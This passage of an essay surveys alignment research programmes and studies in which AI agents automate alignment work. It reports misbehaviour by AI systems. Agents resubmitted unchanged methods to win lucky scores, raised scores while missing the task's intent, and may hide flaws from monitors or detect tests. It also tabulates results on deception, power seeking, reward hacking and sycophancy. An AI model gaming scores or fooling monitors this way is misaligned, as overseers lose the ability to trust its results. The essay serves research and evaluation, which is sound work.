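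July 2027 is still seven months away, and OpenAI could in principle meet the goal without the team, although its own statements give little reason to expect that. Leike allowed in 2023 that AI models might not be capable enough to help, but that excuse looks much weaker now that OpenAI says it has its AI research intern. He also promised that the team would tell the public if it fell short, but it is unclear who would do that now that the team is gone.

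## How later alignment programmes define success

The British government funds two programmes on the safety of advanced AI. One set out to build a particular kind of system, while the other pays for research on two broad questions. Unlike OpenAI, neither programme promises to solve alignment by a set date. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have been automating the parts of alignment research that they know how to score.

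### Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI is a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund high-risk research. The programme began in 2024 with £59 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Its researchers want mathematical guarantees about how an AI system will behave in one job, a much narrower aim than aligning AI in general.

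Suppose the job is balancing an electricity grid:

1. Engineers write a mathematical model of the grid.
2. They state a requirement, for example that the frequency must stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz with a certain probability.
3. An AI system designs a controller and writes a proof that it meets the requirement in the model.
4. A simple program checks the proof.

Nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote the proof, because the checker will reject an invalid proof. But the proof covers only the model of the grid. If the engineers forgot that power lines can carry less power in a heatwave, the controller could fail on the real grid even though the proof is valid. Experts therefore still have to judge the model and the requirement.

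ARIA originally divided the work into three technical areas. The first was to build the language and software for writing models and checking proofs. The second was to use advanced AI to help experts write the models and to train systems they could verify. The third was to demonstrate a safeguarded system in a critical setting and show that it had economic value. The demonstration was close to a specified deliverable, since outsiders could inspect a working controller and its proof.

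The second area was to receive £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, in a single grant. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page specified that the recipient should be a non-profit with strong governance and security. Up to five teams spent three and a half months preparing full proposals, and ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) set a deadline of 1 October 2025. ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed.

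The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained the decision in an interview that ARIA (2025) published that November. He had come to think it more likely than not that he would choose none of the applicants. The last four or five leading AI models had improved so quickly that he expected many of the capabilities he wanted to arrive soon without ARIA's help. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer suggested stopping immediately.

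ARIA then turned the old third area into a new second area for applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes a future in which organisations can responsibly use AI for jobs that require numerical assurances of safety, such as balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials. As a sign of how fast AI is advancing, it cites a Claude model that rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a task estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks.

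ARIA stopped funding the research because it expected somebody else to do it, rather than because the research had failed or the money had run out. That seems a good reason to save £18 million. The decision carries some risk, because a model that is good at rebuilding software may be worse at describing a power grid, and because ARIA will now depend on AI companies for something it had wanted a carefully governed non-profit to develop. The new emphasis on adoption also makes success a little harder to judge, since a company might use the tools without needing the guarantees.

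### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with £15 million. Its partners included Canada's equivalent institute, ARIA, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic funders, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reported that OpenAI and Microsoft joined in early 2026, bringing total funding to £27 million.

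That is less than half of Safeguarded AI's original budget, but a lot for this field. Transformer calculated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work and Transformer's own main funder, spent only about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, called alignment "urgent and under-resourced" in the UK government's launch announcement.

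The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* divides the problem into two questions: how people can prevent AI systems from doing dangerous things even if the systems try, and how developers can design systems that don't try.

Researchers can test answers to the first question more directly. They might tell a model to hide security flaws in 100 programs and count how many a monitor catches. If it catches 95, they know how well the monitor works against that model and those flaws, though a more capable model might hide them better. The second question is harder to test, because a model that never misbehaves in a test may have good aims or may have detected the test. Neither question has an endpoint, so the project as a whole remains open-ended.

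Scientists propose research on questions the funders chose. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and DIGIT reported that researchers could also get up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. About one in 13 succeeded, and the average grant was roughly £450,000.

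The winners work in eight countries, in fields that include mathematics, economics and cognitive science. One is LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which wants to build a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. The UK AI Security Institute says the first round provides over £27 million for more than 60 projects. It planned to reopen applications in summer 2026.

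Spreading the money this widely makes sense when nobody knows which approach will work. It also makes the results harder for any one backer to steer, which is useful because several backers sell AI systems and would benefit if people thought alignment was under control. But 60 successful projects could still leave both questions open. The funders can judge each project, and the programme will most likely end for lack of money.

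### Letting AI agents work on what people can score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) used a measure that OpenAI's Superalignment team had invented, the performance gap recovered. Jan Leike, formerly of OpenAI, was among the Anthropic researchers. Nine Claude agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under a weak supervisor. After 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, they had recovered 97 percent of the gap on a set of chat data.

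A larger study followed in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked whether agents could reduce ten known kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

1. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposed a training method.
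2. It described the method in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards.
3. A separate AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result for all five agents to see.

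The score was again the share of a gap that the method closed, this time between the untrained model and a perfect result. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean. A method that closes 90, 90 and 10 percent of three gaps has an ordinary average of 63 percent but a geometric mean of 43 percent. If it closes none of the third gap, its score is zero. The agents therefore had to improve the model's results on every test. The researchers also threw out any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

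An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the best result for each failure:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
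| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group shape its answer | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

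For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, so the gains were not just an artefact of the scoring. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and almost always did better in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. A full run of five agents cost about $960 in model use, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

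Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that agents closed 85 percent of the gap for deception and people closed 20 percent. The human figure is apparently an average, since the best human idea closed more than half. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. People submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best. Some of the advantage from keeping the best is luck. If 150 methods all truly closed 50 percent of a gap, and the scores had a standard error of five points, the best would appear to close about 63 percent.

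The researchers found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but more determined cheating might have been harder to catch.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet closed 65 percent of the safety gap in about 60 hours, close to the 72 percent that Anthropic's full alignment training achieved. This resembles Superalignment's plan to have one AI system help align a stronger one. However, the early version of Opus had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet was trying to improve results on the same audit that produced the score.

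### When the difficulty is judging the research

All of this required people to decide first what to measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could judge which research was worth doing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety projects, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, first alone and then in discussion with a partner.

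At first the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. After discussion, they agreed 49 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 percent only for judgements that a researcher had discussed and felt strongly confident about. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices an estimated 77 percent of the time.

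The best of 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, matched the choices 60 percent of the time, and chance could explain all the other models' scores. With 19 models and so few pairs, even Fable 5's score could be partly luck, though it improved when the model had more time to reason. Fable 5 also reached 58 percent in a harder version of the test, in which it rated each proposal separately.

Models may be better at judging proposals than the headline result suggests. Fable 5 got 69 percent right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. On those 18, models tended to reward the proposal that answered the question more directly, although the researchers had told them not to. A reader of the online post about *TASTE* also objected that people had discussed their judgements while the models had not. One of the researchers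 accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models did worse than pairs of people did after a discussion.

The low agreement among researchers is more worrying for anyone running a programme. If experienced researchers usually can't agree which of two proposals is better, a funder can't use their opinions to tell whether its research is improving. Even if a model had matched all 92 choices, that would only have shown that it could predict the researchers' preferences, because nobody carried out the projects to see which were useful.

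Models do much better when they can use experimental results to correct their choices. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight research problems with numerical scores and let them choose the experiments, which a fixed coding agent ran. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing power of the best human expert to reach the same score. The comparison with TASTE is imperfect because these models saw results as they worked, whereas those in TASTE judged proposals on paper. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written proposals with what scientists in four fields went on to publish. The models chose similar broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. That may partly reflect scientific fashion, since published work is not always the best work.

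Managers of alignment programmes can give agents a problem like sycophancy, set a target and check the result, but they can't yet do the same for choosing what to work on next or judging whether the combined results make a powerful system safe.

### Do enough measured parts add up?

Some researchers think the field should measure more. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the blogger frmsaul (2026) argued for building many more tasks with a clear score, because AI companies already do this for research that makes AI more capable. People would then have more time to study possible threats and invent new measures. frmsaul conceded that scored tasks alone would not automate the whole field, since somebody must decide which scores are worth raising.

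The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a stronger version in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, arguing that agents can use measurable research to improve the methods for evaluating everything else. For example, researchers could train 100 models, give half of them a hidden aim, and have agents compete to build a detector. The researchers know which models have the hidden aim, so they can score the detectors. A good detector might then help people judge models whose aims they don't know.

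Somebody still has to judge whether a detector that finds planted aims will also find ones that arose by accident. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving (the chief scientist of the institute behind the Alignment Project) argue that this sort of judgement could go so badly wrong that automated research produces a convincing but false case that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

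The main worry in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* is that mistakes will be related. The post version explains that copies of one AI model share their training, and that studies often share assumptions. Suppose five tests each miss a dangerous system one time in five. All five will miss it once in 3,125 times if they fail independently, but one time in five if they share the same blind spot. An overall safety assessment can therefore be wrong even when no single piece of evidence is.

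Chen and colleagues' results give some reason to take this seriously. Their agents and the monitor checking the code all used the same Claude model. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the proposed methods used the same basic technique, following one influential paper. This did not hurt the scores, but nearly all the methods would have shared any flaw in that technique that the tests could not detect.

The scores may also be unreliable. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant shortcomings in how they measure risk. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by researchers at Arcadia Impact, described agents that raised a score while missing the spirit of the task. Each run also left a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled changes, which often misled people who looked through them.

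Nobody has shown that fixes for individual failures can't add up to an aligned model. Researchers could test this by having agents work on nine of the ten kinds of failure, then checking whether the tenth had improved as well. If it usually had, that would suggest the work also helps with failures nobody has thought of yet. Chen and colleagues held back a test for each failure but told the agents which failure to fix. They also warn that fixing one failure can make another worse, which is why Sonnet had to work on all ten together.
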